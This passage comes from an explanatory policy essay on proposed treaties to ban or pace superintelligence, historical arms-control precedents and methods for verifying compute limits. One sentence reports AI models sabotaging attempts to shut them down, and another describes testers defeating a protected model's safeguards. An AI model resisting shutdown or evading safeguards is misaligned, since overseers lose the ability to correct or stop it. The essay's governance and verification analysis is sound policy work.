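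The experts could instead judge whether researchers had solved particular problems. One is proving mathematically that a system cannot produce certain harmful outputs, though many developers consider such proofs out of reach. Another is making a system resistant to misuse, which can be tested. Finke describes a trial by Zou and colleagues in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. Once the challenge was open to the public, several people managed all ten within five days. Relaxing a treaty's limits on the basis of the first result would have been premature.

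Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The treaty would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it.

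Finke sets the notice period for withdrawal at four months, based on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins to build a data centre for them. Members need to be free to act before the data centre is finished, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. This notice period is short but not extraordinary, falling at the 28th percentile in a collection of 86 international agreements. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause altogether if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

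This reasoning assumes a compute limit close to what a current frontier training run uses. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a newcomer could break the rules with a much smaller facility, which it could build sooner. It would still need a large facility to overtake the models the United States and China already have.

The MIRI draft's restrictions continue until both superpowers agree to lift them, while Finke's end after five years unless the parties agree to extend them. A country that wants to resume racing could therefore end Finke's restrictions by refusing an extension. More governments would probably sign Finke's version, but it would protect them for less time. If alignment takes decades, as MIRI expects, five years of restraint followed by a race might achieve very little.

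### Who wants a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, calls outright prevention the common-sense response to a risk of extinction. A coalition this broad is politically valuable, but the short statement does not commit anyone to inspections, research bans or air strikes.

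Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (*Persuasion*, June 2026) that a ban is enforceable because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and NVIDIA designs most of the leading chips. Miotti adds that satellites can detect large data centres, and that more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have called for binding limits on superintelligence.

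These bottlenecks would make it hard for a newcomer to build a secret AI industry. They would be less useful against China, which is developing its own chip supply chain, or the United States, whose companies already own enormous numbers of chips. Miotti also points out that people once called nuclear non-proliferation unrealistic, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But fear of retaliation could explain the lack of nuclear attacks as well as treaties could.

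After the attack on Hugging Face, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. World leaders spoke at the United Nations that week about restraining the AI race. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions.

### Is a ban infeasible?

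In June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement. His *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers. Amodei considers a ban infeasible. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, takes Amodei's position to be that others will go ahead regardless.

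Supporters of a ban can answer that this describes what governments want today, which may change after a disaster. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft so leaders would have a text ready if that happened. They also sketch a gradual approach in which the United States and China begin with a joint declaration, then exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems and announce large training runs in advance, and only later accept limits.

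The objection also counts against Amodei's own plan, which ends with democracies coordinating with authoritarian states. A slowdown would need much of the same monitoring and enforcement as a ban. Governments might agree to it more readily because each country would give up less. But inspectors would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden frontier training, which is harder than checking that nobody is doing any.

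### Is a ban undesirable?

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up valuable technology and the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors, and create powers that governments could abuse. They think a 10% chance of extinction, which many experts consider about right, justifies this, because regulators reject far smaller risks in industries such as nuclear power. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%.

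Amodei's best reply is that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong, so it isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If care can reduce a 10% risk to a small fraction of that, a ban lasting decades would lead to many deaths that better medicine could have prevented. In January, Amodei (2026) also complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 had demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. By September, though, he thought the evidence justified slowing down.

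Miotti would answer that one careful company does not make the world safe, because nothing stops a careless one from building superintelligence a few months later. This is a strong argument for rules that bind every developer, but those rules could be strict safety requirements instead of a ban. Supporting a ban also requires believing that nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely at any speed. Scher and colleagues believe this, and they consider it irresponsible to bet on AI solving alignment, because early systems may be too weak to do the work or too untrustworthy to be given it.

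Both sides fear tyranny, but from different causes. Amodei worries that if democracies don't build advanced AI, authoritarian states will. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence, with little public oversight, while a treaty would give societies time to build safeguards. Their reply is persuasive as long as the treaty holds. Amodei's fear would come true if a dictatorship cheated successfully, or if the treaty collapsed after democracies had dismantled their leading projects.

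The AI Futures Project wants something between a ban and a race. Under its plan, Axios reports, the United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown while companies in several countries continued towards superintelligence over perhaps a decade. The employees of frontier AI companies who signed the open letter ask for less. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they want American support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, and they leave open how governments should use those tools.

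## What does the record of past treaties suggest?

A ban on superintelligence or a verified slowdown would require the leading countries to hold back a technology they consider powerful. States have sometimes done this by treaty, but rarely with a weapon they thought decisive. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) surveyed attempts to restrain weapons since ancient times and concluded that states usually compete without agreed limits.

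The seven treaties below show the main ways restraint has worked or failed. The dates give the year each treaty was agreed and, if it has ended, the year it expired.

| Treaty | What it restricts | Did it hold? | Likely cause of the result | Is that cause present for superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922–1936) | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Mostly, until Japan left | High costs, and ships that rivals could count | Partly: data centres are costly and visible, but their use is not |
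| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The spread of nuclear weapons beyond five countries | Mostly | The great powers kept their own weapons and pressed others to do without | Only if the leaders may keep advanced AI |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972–2002) | Defences against long-range missiles | Yes, with one serious Soviet violation | Neither side expected to win a race | Only if a lead would not last |
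| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | Not in the Soviet Union | Low military value, no inspections | Low value: no |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Yes, with some illegal production | Substitutes and trade measures | Trade measures: yes. Substitutes: only for some uses |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | All chemical weapons | Mostly, but not in Syria | Limited value, horror, fear of retaliation | Mostly no |
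| Protocol on Blinding Lasers (1995) | Lasers designed to blind permanently | Yes | Little value, and other weapons would do | No |

### Weapons the great powers could do without

President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention, because his government saw little military use for them. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) argues that such low opinions of the weapons made the convention easier to agree and made checking compliance seem less important. The convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat, but Boris Yeltsin, the Russian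 president, admitted the treaty violation in 1992.

Trager still thinks the convention has done good, because hardly any state now claims to have such weapons and scientists could not admit to working on them. That defence is much weaker for superintelligence, because a single secret project could be enough to build one that nobody controls, whereas a treaty that nearly everyone obeys can greatly reduce the danger from anthrax.

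Chemical weapons are more useful in battle, since the threat of gas forces soldiers to fight in masks. But an enemy with gas can retaliate, and Scharre and Lamberth think this fear restrains states more than the law does. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention added inspectors, and by July 2023 its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. Syria joined in 2013 and went on gassing its own people, who could not retaliate. A country facing a rival's superintelligence might be just as helpless, so fear of retaliation would no longer protect an AI treaty once a member had broken it and succeeded in building one.

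The ban on blinding lasers is encouraging in one respect, because governments agreed to it before such weapons were in general use. However, they gave up little, since armies may still use lasers to dazzle an enemy temporarily and have many other ways to put a soldier out of action.

Nuclear weapons are different, because every great power considers them decisive. The Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep theirs. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, reversed that decision before the notice period ended, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. No other member has used the withdrawal clause, as Finke notes.

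American policy deserves credit alongside the treaty. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Trager says more bluntly that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". A similar bargain for AI would let the United States and China keep advanced systems and stop everyone else from building them. Both governments might like that, but it would not slow the race between them.

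### Limits on weapons that mattered

The Washington Naval Treaty is a better precedent for pacing, because battleships were among the most powerful weapons of their day. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were starting a race to build warships that none could comfortably afford. In 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to build almost no new battleships for ten years. They also capped the total tonnage of their battle fleets, in a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan.

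*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why limits on large ships worked when broader limits on arms failed. Spies could find out what a shipyard was building, so nobody needed inspectors. Limits on armies and smaller weapons would have required inspections, which France insisted on to make sure Germany stayed weaker. Britain resisted inspections because they might reveal its own weaknesses.

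The treaty also pushed navies towards other weapons. It limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies built more of them. Japan turned two unfinished capital ships into the aircraft carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. By then carriers were replacing battleships as the most important warships. A limit on pretraining could similarly push AI companies towards reinforcement learning. Japan resented its smaller share and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty ended two years later.

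In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide defences against each other's long-range missiles. The defences of the time worked poorly, and either country could overwhelm the other's by building more missiles. Satellites could also see the large radars these defences needed. In 1983 an American satellite found a radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union denied the violation for years, but admitted it in 1989 and later dismantled the radar.

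The United States legally withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. President George W. Bush said that the treaty stopped the country from defending itself against missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states, and that the Soviet Union no longer existed. The treaty had lasted while both parties thought it made them safer.

Whether an AI treaty could last in the same way depends on what the leading country expects to gain from its lead. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that some nuclear agreements depended on each superpower accepting that it could not escape the other's weapons. If a small lead in AI could become a permanent monopoly, the leading country would have no comparable reason to accept limits or even monitoring. If rivals usually catch up, both countries gain from avoiding surprises.

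### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol is the clearest example of countries giving up a useful technology almost completely. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and propelled sprays, but they also destroyed the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs. As the science and the substitutes improved, they tightened this to a complete phase-out, and every country eventually joined.

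Substitutes made it easier to give up CFCs. People did not mind which chemicals were in their refrigerators and spray cans as long as they worked, and chemical companies could make money from the replacements. AI built for a single purpose could similarly replace general-purpose AI in diagnosing disease or designing drugs. But a government that wants superintelligence for military power wants its general ability, which no narrow system can provide.

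Trade measures carry over better to AI. Members could not trade the listed chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. An AI treaty could restrict trade in chips in the same way, as the MIRI draft proposes, though this would put little pressure on a country that made its own.

Cheating on the ozone treaty also leaves evidence in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. Air measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted. A secret training run would leave nothing in the atmosphere for other countries to measure.

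The Vienna Convention of 1985, which preceded the Montreal Protocol, committed countries to research but required no binding cuts. Starting without cuts was tolerable because ozone loss was slow. Finke argues that AI moves too fast for this approach, so an AI agreement would need limits from the start and could leave the conditions for relaxing them until later.

### When is restraint likely?

Scharre and Lamberth separate the reasons states want arms control from the conditions that make it practical. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems. An agreement is more likely to work if its limits are clear, armies can obey them, each party can see what the others are doing, and few countries have to take part.

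Military value matters most of these factors, and it is the least favourable to a treaty on superintelligence. An AI that could outthink every general, engineer and spy might be worth more than any existing weapon. But it would have that value only if its owner could control it, so a government that shared MIRI's doubts about control would have a selfish reason to stop. Proof that alignment is failing could therefore do more for a treaty than moral appeals. Even that might not be enough, since Soviet leaders spent heavily on biological weapons that could have spread back to their own people.

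Horror has helped restrict mainly weapons that cause a particular kind of injury, such as poisoning or blindness. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so it has injured nobody. Scharre and Lamberth note that people did not fully grasp the horror of poison gas or nuclear weapons until someone used them. A first demonstration of superintelligence might come too late to be useful. Lesser incidents could still change opinion, as the attack on Hugging Face did among some politicians and researchers.

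A clear line helps each side to recognise a violation. "No gas" was a clear rule, but Scharre and Lamberth compare "no AI" to a nineteenth-century promise of no industrialisation. Complete bans have usually held better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Early limits on submarines and bombers permitted attacks on certain targets, and armed forces abandoned those limits under the pressure of war. This favours a ban on superintelligence over a slowdown, though only if governments can define what they are banning. But complicated rules have worked in peacetime when only two countries had to agree on them, as in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) between Washington and Moscow. A slowdown agreed between the United States and China could be similar.

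Few countries lead in AI, which is the condition that most favours a treaty, but it also means that a treaty without them would achieve little. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) recommends following the campaign against cluster bombs, in which a coalition set a deadline and allowed majority votes so that no single country could block a text. The resulting convention has 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China are not among them, and Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster bombs since. A treaty of this kind can make a weapon disreputable, but it would not stop a superintelligence project in a country that had refused to sign.

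### The value of catching a cheat

Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model shows how easy it must be to catch a cheat. One state might secretly arm itself, and its rival rewards it for not doing so. Suppose that in any given period cheating succeeds with probability λ, and that if it does not succeed, the rival notices the attempt with probability τ. Let S be the most the rival can offer as a reward, which is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war. Let G be what the cheat gains by succeeding, compared with being caught. If cheating itself costs nothing, a deal can hold when

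[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the gain multiplied by the chance of winning it. Suppose λ is 10%. If the rival would notice 20% of unfinished attempts, a deal can hold as long as the prize is at most 2.8 times the reward. If the rival would notice 90%, the limit rises to 9.1 times.

Suppose progress is so fast that cheating succeeds half the time before anyone can respond. Even if the rival would notice 90% of unfinished attempts, the limit on G is only 1.9 times the reward. A fast takeoff therefore undermines a treaty by making the prize larger and detection less useful. Belief in the danger matters so much because G shrinks if a cheat expects to lose control of what it builds, and a deal can then survive with much weaker monitoring.

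Letting in inspectors raises the chance of detecting cheating, but it also shows a rival where a country is weak. Coe and Vaynman argue this trade-off is the main reason arms control is rare. In their account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War, even though it no longer had forbidden weapons to hide, because it feared the United States would use the inspections to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The resulting doubt about whether Iraq still had such weapons helped bring about the 2003 war.

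Nuclear testing led to a similar dispute. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban needed inspectors. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its territory and the United States wanted seven, as Daley recounts. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

This trade-off is more severe for some technologies than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 kinds of weapon. They found hardly any agreements on technologies that are common throughout the economy and whose military and civilian versions look alike, such as drones and cyber weapons. Inspectors would have to look closely to find a violation, and would learn too much unrelated information in the process. It is also hard to tell from outside whether nuclear technology is military or civilian, but it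 has few uses, so inspectors see less that is unrelated to their task.

Everyday AI is more like drones and cyber weapons, while training a frontier model is more like nuclear work because it happens in a small number of very large facilities. But these facilities may also serve paying customers and the armed forces, and Daley notes that inspectors could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. An agreement that required separate sites for frontier training would be easier to verify than one that covered every data centre.

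### Arms control before the weapon exists

A ban on superintelligence would be anticipatory arms control, an agreement on a weapon that nobody has built yet. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (*Arms Control Today*, July 2026) that AI companies can change global security faster than governments can write rules. They want governments, companies and security experts to shape the technology together while they still have a choice. Early action has an advantage because armies have not yet built their plans around the weapon and companies do not yet depend on it.

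In April 2026, more than 100 experts from companies, governments and universities met at Asilomar, where biologists held their 1975 conference, to discuss how AI affects nuclear and biological weapons. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) has a narrower aim than preventing superintelligence. It proposes a standing forum in which developers and security experts would decide which new capabilities need limits. Developers often notice a dangerous capability first, but may need a weapons expert to judge how serious it is. The forum could give governments earlier warning, but it could not make companies accept its advice.

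Predicting how a technology will develop is hard. At The Hague in 1899, governments banned shells whose purpose was to spread poison gas, but in 1915 Germany released gas from canisters instead. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that early rules work better when they cover a weapon's purpose, as the ban on lasers intended to blind does, than when they depend on technical details. This advice is hard to follow for AI because inspectors cannot safely test for superintelligence and would have to rely on limits on compute, a technical detail.

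Canfil (2019), in *Controlling Tomorrow*, gives another reason why such agreements are rare. States keep new weapons research secret so that rivals can't copy it, but secrecy also hides how close the rivals are. By the time the leader finds out, the weapon is usually on its way. An early agreement therefore appeals mainly to a leader with reason to expect a short lead. Canfil supports this with two little-known cases (weather-altering weapons and deep-seabed launch systems) and data on early agreements since 1850.

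By this reasoning, AI is more promising for a treaty than most technologies. Chinese companies publish many of their models, so American officials can see that America's lead is only a few months. An early deal would appeal to them if they expect China to catch up, but not if they think a few months' lead is enough to win.

### The argument from cheating

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, published the opposite case in July 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China has two reasons to want a treaty. China could cheat while American courts made American companies obey, and the treaty could slow the United States down while China caught up. They cite German rearmament in breach of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance. They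 think the United States should develop AI as fast as possible and deny chips and expertise to its adversaries.

In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, from the same institute, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that the United States wants a stable world while its rivals want to overturn the present order, so they share no purpose that a treaty could serve. An August paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the United States hesitates to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. There is some truth in this. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty but did not leave until 2019. A five-year delay in responding to a secret superintelligence project would be far too long.

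The historical evidence is more mixed than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. The victors imposed the Versailles Treaty on a defeated Germany, so it is weak evidence about limits that rivals accept voluntarily. It failed because other governments knew about Germany's violations but did not act. The Krasnoyarsk radar case shows that a superpower can catch another cheating, insist on a remedy and eventually get one. The Soviet biological weapons programme is much stronger evidence for the sceptics, though the treaty it broke had no inspectors.

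An agreement can be worthwhile even if a country wants it partly to slow a rival. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage as one of three ordinary aims of arms control negotiations, alongside disarmament and stability, and finds that the Nixon administration combined them in the ABM Treaty. The United States would keep its lead over China if an AI treaty slowed both countries' companies equally, and would lose ground only if the treaty restrained American companies more.

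Dodge and Hochberg also leave out the possibility that the winner loses control of its AI. A largely AI-written part of their article describes AI models that sabotaged attempts to shut them down, yet the article recommends moving as quickly as possible. A treaty that China might break is a bad choice for the United States if racing is safe for the winner, but it could be the better choice if racing carries a substantial risk of extinction and the United States can detect a violation in time to respond.

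### The treaties nobody signed

People looking for precedents tend to start with treaties that governments signed. Hatz found, for example, that researchers on military AI draw on START, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and the chemical and biological weapons conventions. If governments tried to negotiate 100 limits on weapons, signed 20 and kept 15, a study of the signed treaties would find that 75% succeeded, even though only 15% of the attempts did.

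Collecting more treaties can't show how often negotiations failed, because the collection would include only agreements that governments reached. Wan and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. They counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), nuclear-armed states are now investing in deterrence rather than cooperation.

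States also tend to ban weapons they can do without. The ban on blinding lasers may have held mainly because armies had little interest in them. A list of treaties also leaves out unwritten restraint. Scharre and Lamberth, for example, count the neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation, as a case where the superpowers held back without a formal agreement.

Vaynman and Volpe start from a list of weapons, including those that no treaty ever limited, which reduces the bias from studying only the weapons that treaties did limit. They find that hardly any agreements emerged on drones, cyber weapons and space technology, which is therefore better evidence about AI than the survival of any famous treaty. This finding is strong evidence that a general agreement on AI is unlikely, but weaker evidence against an agreement limited to the few sites that can train a frontier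 model.

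## Could anyone check that limits on AI are kept?

Even if an agreement covered only the few sites that can train a frontier model, each government would still need assurance that its rival had no other sites. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States might pause frontier AI if the risks became intolerable, Vance said he did not know, partly because China might carry on. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* treats this as an assurance dilemma, in which two rivals would both gain from a deal but neither can tell whether the other will keep it.

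Inspectors would need to know where the chips are, what they are computing, how large each training run is and what research people are doing. Tracking chips matters for nearly every kind of limit. As Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, even a waiting period for new models is worthless if a company can run them on chips nobody is watching. Auditors must therefore confirm that the computing they can see matches what the company declared, and that there is none they can't see.

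| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Missing or smuggled chips | The size of a country's AI industry | Sellers have records, but no international register exists |
| Satellites and power monitoring | Large data centres | Little that is not already visible | Available, but only useful for large sites |
| Inspectors on site | Undeclared equipment, false records | Potentially everything they see | Possible at once, if governments agreed |
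| Rechecking sampled computations | Work that differs from what the operator declared | Very little, if the design works | A proposal |
| Sensors on power cables | Training disguised as permitted work | When and how hard the chips work | A laboratory demonstration |
| Cryptographic proofs | A response from the wrong model | Almost nothing | A slow prototype |
| Devices built into chips | The size and type of a training run | Depends on the design | No version that rivals both trust |
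| Intelligence gathering | Hidden sites and plans | Whatever spies can steal | In use |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Forbidden research | Trade secrets | Patchy |

### Finding the chips

A register would begin at the factory, where the maker would record each chip's serial number. Each buyer would report where its chips went, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those locations to check that the chips were there. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues propose that police and intelligence agencies look for them by combining sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use and surprise inspections.

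Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so a data centre with 100,000 H100s needs nearly 130 megawatts before cooling, as much as a small city. It also needs substations and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. The sixteen chips that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored facilities draw about 20 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an ordinary commercial building. Satellite images also can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

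### Checking what the chips do

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors could work beside the staff, question them and examine the hardware by hand. But an inspector who can confirm the size of a training run may also learn, and remember, how the company does it. Software can be written to delete the information it checks. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, which showed how several parties could inspect a program together and then run it on data that none of them wanted to reveal.

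A more ambitious design comes from Naci Cankaya, whose draft *If you can't trust then verify* explains it for a general audience. A glass splitter copies everything that leaves a data centre to a computer owned by the inspecting country. For each output, that computer calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the output but does not reveal its contents. The operator passes on the hash after checking that nothing else is leaving with it. The inspecting country later picks outputs at random. In a sealed room, both countries' computers repeat the calculations that produced them, using the original inputs and model weights, and only a verdict leaves the room.

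If a share q of the outputs break the rules, the chance that n random checks all miss them is (1 − q)^n, which falls below 5% once q exceeds about 3/n. Three hundred clean checks therefore rule out cheating on more than 1% of outputs with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the data centre. Spreading the cheating over a longer period would not help the operator. A centre with 100,000 H100s does 10^24 operations in about seven hours. If inspectors made 300 checks a day, spread evenly over all the centre's work, nearly 90 would fall on seven hours' worth of cheating, whether the operator did it in one night or over a year.

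Cankaya's checks cover only what leaves the building. An operator could answer every customer honestly while training a forbidden model on spare chips, so inspectors also have to account for computing that produces no output. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested one way to do this, using an external coil to measure the current flowing to an AI chip. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work (idling and running an existing model). The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. In another test, it caught all 188 episodes of training interleaved with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

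At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could probably ignore most of them, because a frontier training run uses thousands of chips at once and a false alarm may affect only one. The detector's greater weakness is that it relies on the operator to record only permitted work. If the operator trains a model during the recording, the detector can miss later training without any sign that it has failed.

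Cryptography offers a check that does not require trusting either side's sensors. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that it produced a given response. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. That makes proving every response infeasible, but proving one in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the computing bill. Like Cankaya's checks, these proofs cannot rule out other work on the same chips.

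Verifying training is harder than verifying the use of a finished model. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, and the developer may go long stretches without saving a version that an auditor could start from. Repeating one of those stretches to check it might occupy the whole data centre. Newer methods divide training among groups of chips that rarely need to communicate, so auditors might be able to repeat the work of just one group. But these methods would also make it easier to spread a secret training run over several sites.

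Lui (2026) explains in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* that checking only the use of existing models could support a complete pause on training, but a rule that allowed some training would need checks on the training itself. If researchers develop only the easier tools for checking use, governments that want a slowdown may be able to verify only a complete pause.

A cap on capability research also requires auditors to sort a company's work into categories. Larsen and Dean would have each company keep a database of every job its chips run, including the user, model and data. They concede that logs alone would not stop a determined cheater, but think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that meant six percentage points of the company's total compute, a company capped at 15% could be using 21% for capability research.

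### Devices inside the chips

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed using the chips themselves to collect the evidence. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights held in its memory. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips, and the owner would have to produce a training record that accounted for the fingerprints. The plan also needed a register of chips, since inspectors couldn't get evidence from chips they never found.

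Current AI chips can prove some facts about the software they start up with, but they don't keep the kind of record Shavit described. Rivals would also have to trust the same device. Over decades of arms-control talks, Washington and Moscow never agreed on a chip design both could trust, according to *If you can't trust then verify*. Each feared the other's spies would tamper with it, and researchers have since shown that a manufacturer can hide a flaw from ordinary optical inspection. Cankaya therefore lets each country use its own computers and connects them only by light.

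### Finding forbidden research

A new training method can exist in a few people's heads and a small amount of code, so counting chips will not reveal it. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find it. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a discouraging precedent. It had an enormous staff, but Western governments learned its true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

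AI researchers in democracies can speak more freely than Pasechnik could. California passed a law in 2025 that protects employees of frontier AI companies who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. But it does not cover someone who tells a foreign inspector about a treaty violation, and a Chinese researcher who did so might be prosecuted for espionage. An agreement that relied heavily on whistleblowers would probably expose more American violations than Chinese ones.

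### How inspectors count plutonium

The IAEA's safeguards are the most developed system for checking that civilian technology stays civilian. Each country reports how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, compare the results with the country's accounts, and leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits.

The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material early enough for other countries to react. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb after allowing for waste. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms. The IAEA tries to detect a loss within a month if the plutonium is already separated, and within three months if it is still in spent fuel, because extracting it takes time.

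Measurement errors matter most in the largest plants. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could lose 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, within the margin of error. Seals and cameras have to detect losses that the measurements would miss. A 1% error in an inventory of 100,000 AI chips would be 1,000 chips, which could do 10^24 operations in about a month.

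Catching a violation does not guarantee that anyone can stop it. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. When the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and it later built a bomb.

Breakout time is how long a party needs to reach a forbidden capability once it starts cheating on an agreement or leaves it. For Iran, governments usually meant the time needed to make enough enriched uranium for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal lengthened this from two or three months to about a year by removing centrifuges and most of the enriched uranium. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed its limits on enrichment, and in 2023 a Pentagon official estimated the breakout time at about twelve days. Perry World House judges that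 later American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities have not succeeded.

### Chips compared with fissile material

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) studied three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with enough preparation, checking large-scale AI training need not be harder than problems nuclear inspectors had already managed. That depends largely on whether AI inspectors can rely on tracking chips as the IAEA relies on tracking plutonium and enriched uranium.

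| | Fissile material | AI chips | Easier to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | A small number of plants, mostly under state control | A few factories, mostly TSMC's, with ASML's machines | Similar, until China makes enough of its own |
| Visibility | Gives off radiation, though shielding can hide small amounts | No such signal, though large sites are conspicuous | Fissile material |
| Civilian use | Mostly power stations and research reactors | Businesses of every kind | Fissile material |
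| Copying | Impossible | Impossible for chips, easy for the models they train | Fissile material |
| Progress | The amount needed for a bomb changes little | The compute needed falls about threefold a year | Fissile material |
| Lifetime | Plutonium lasts for thousands of years | Chips fail or become outdated within several years | Chips |

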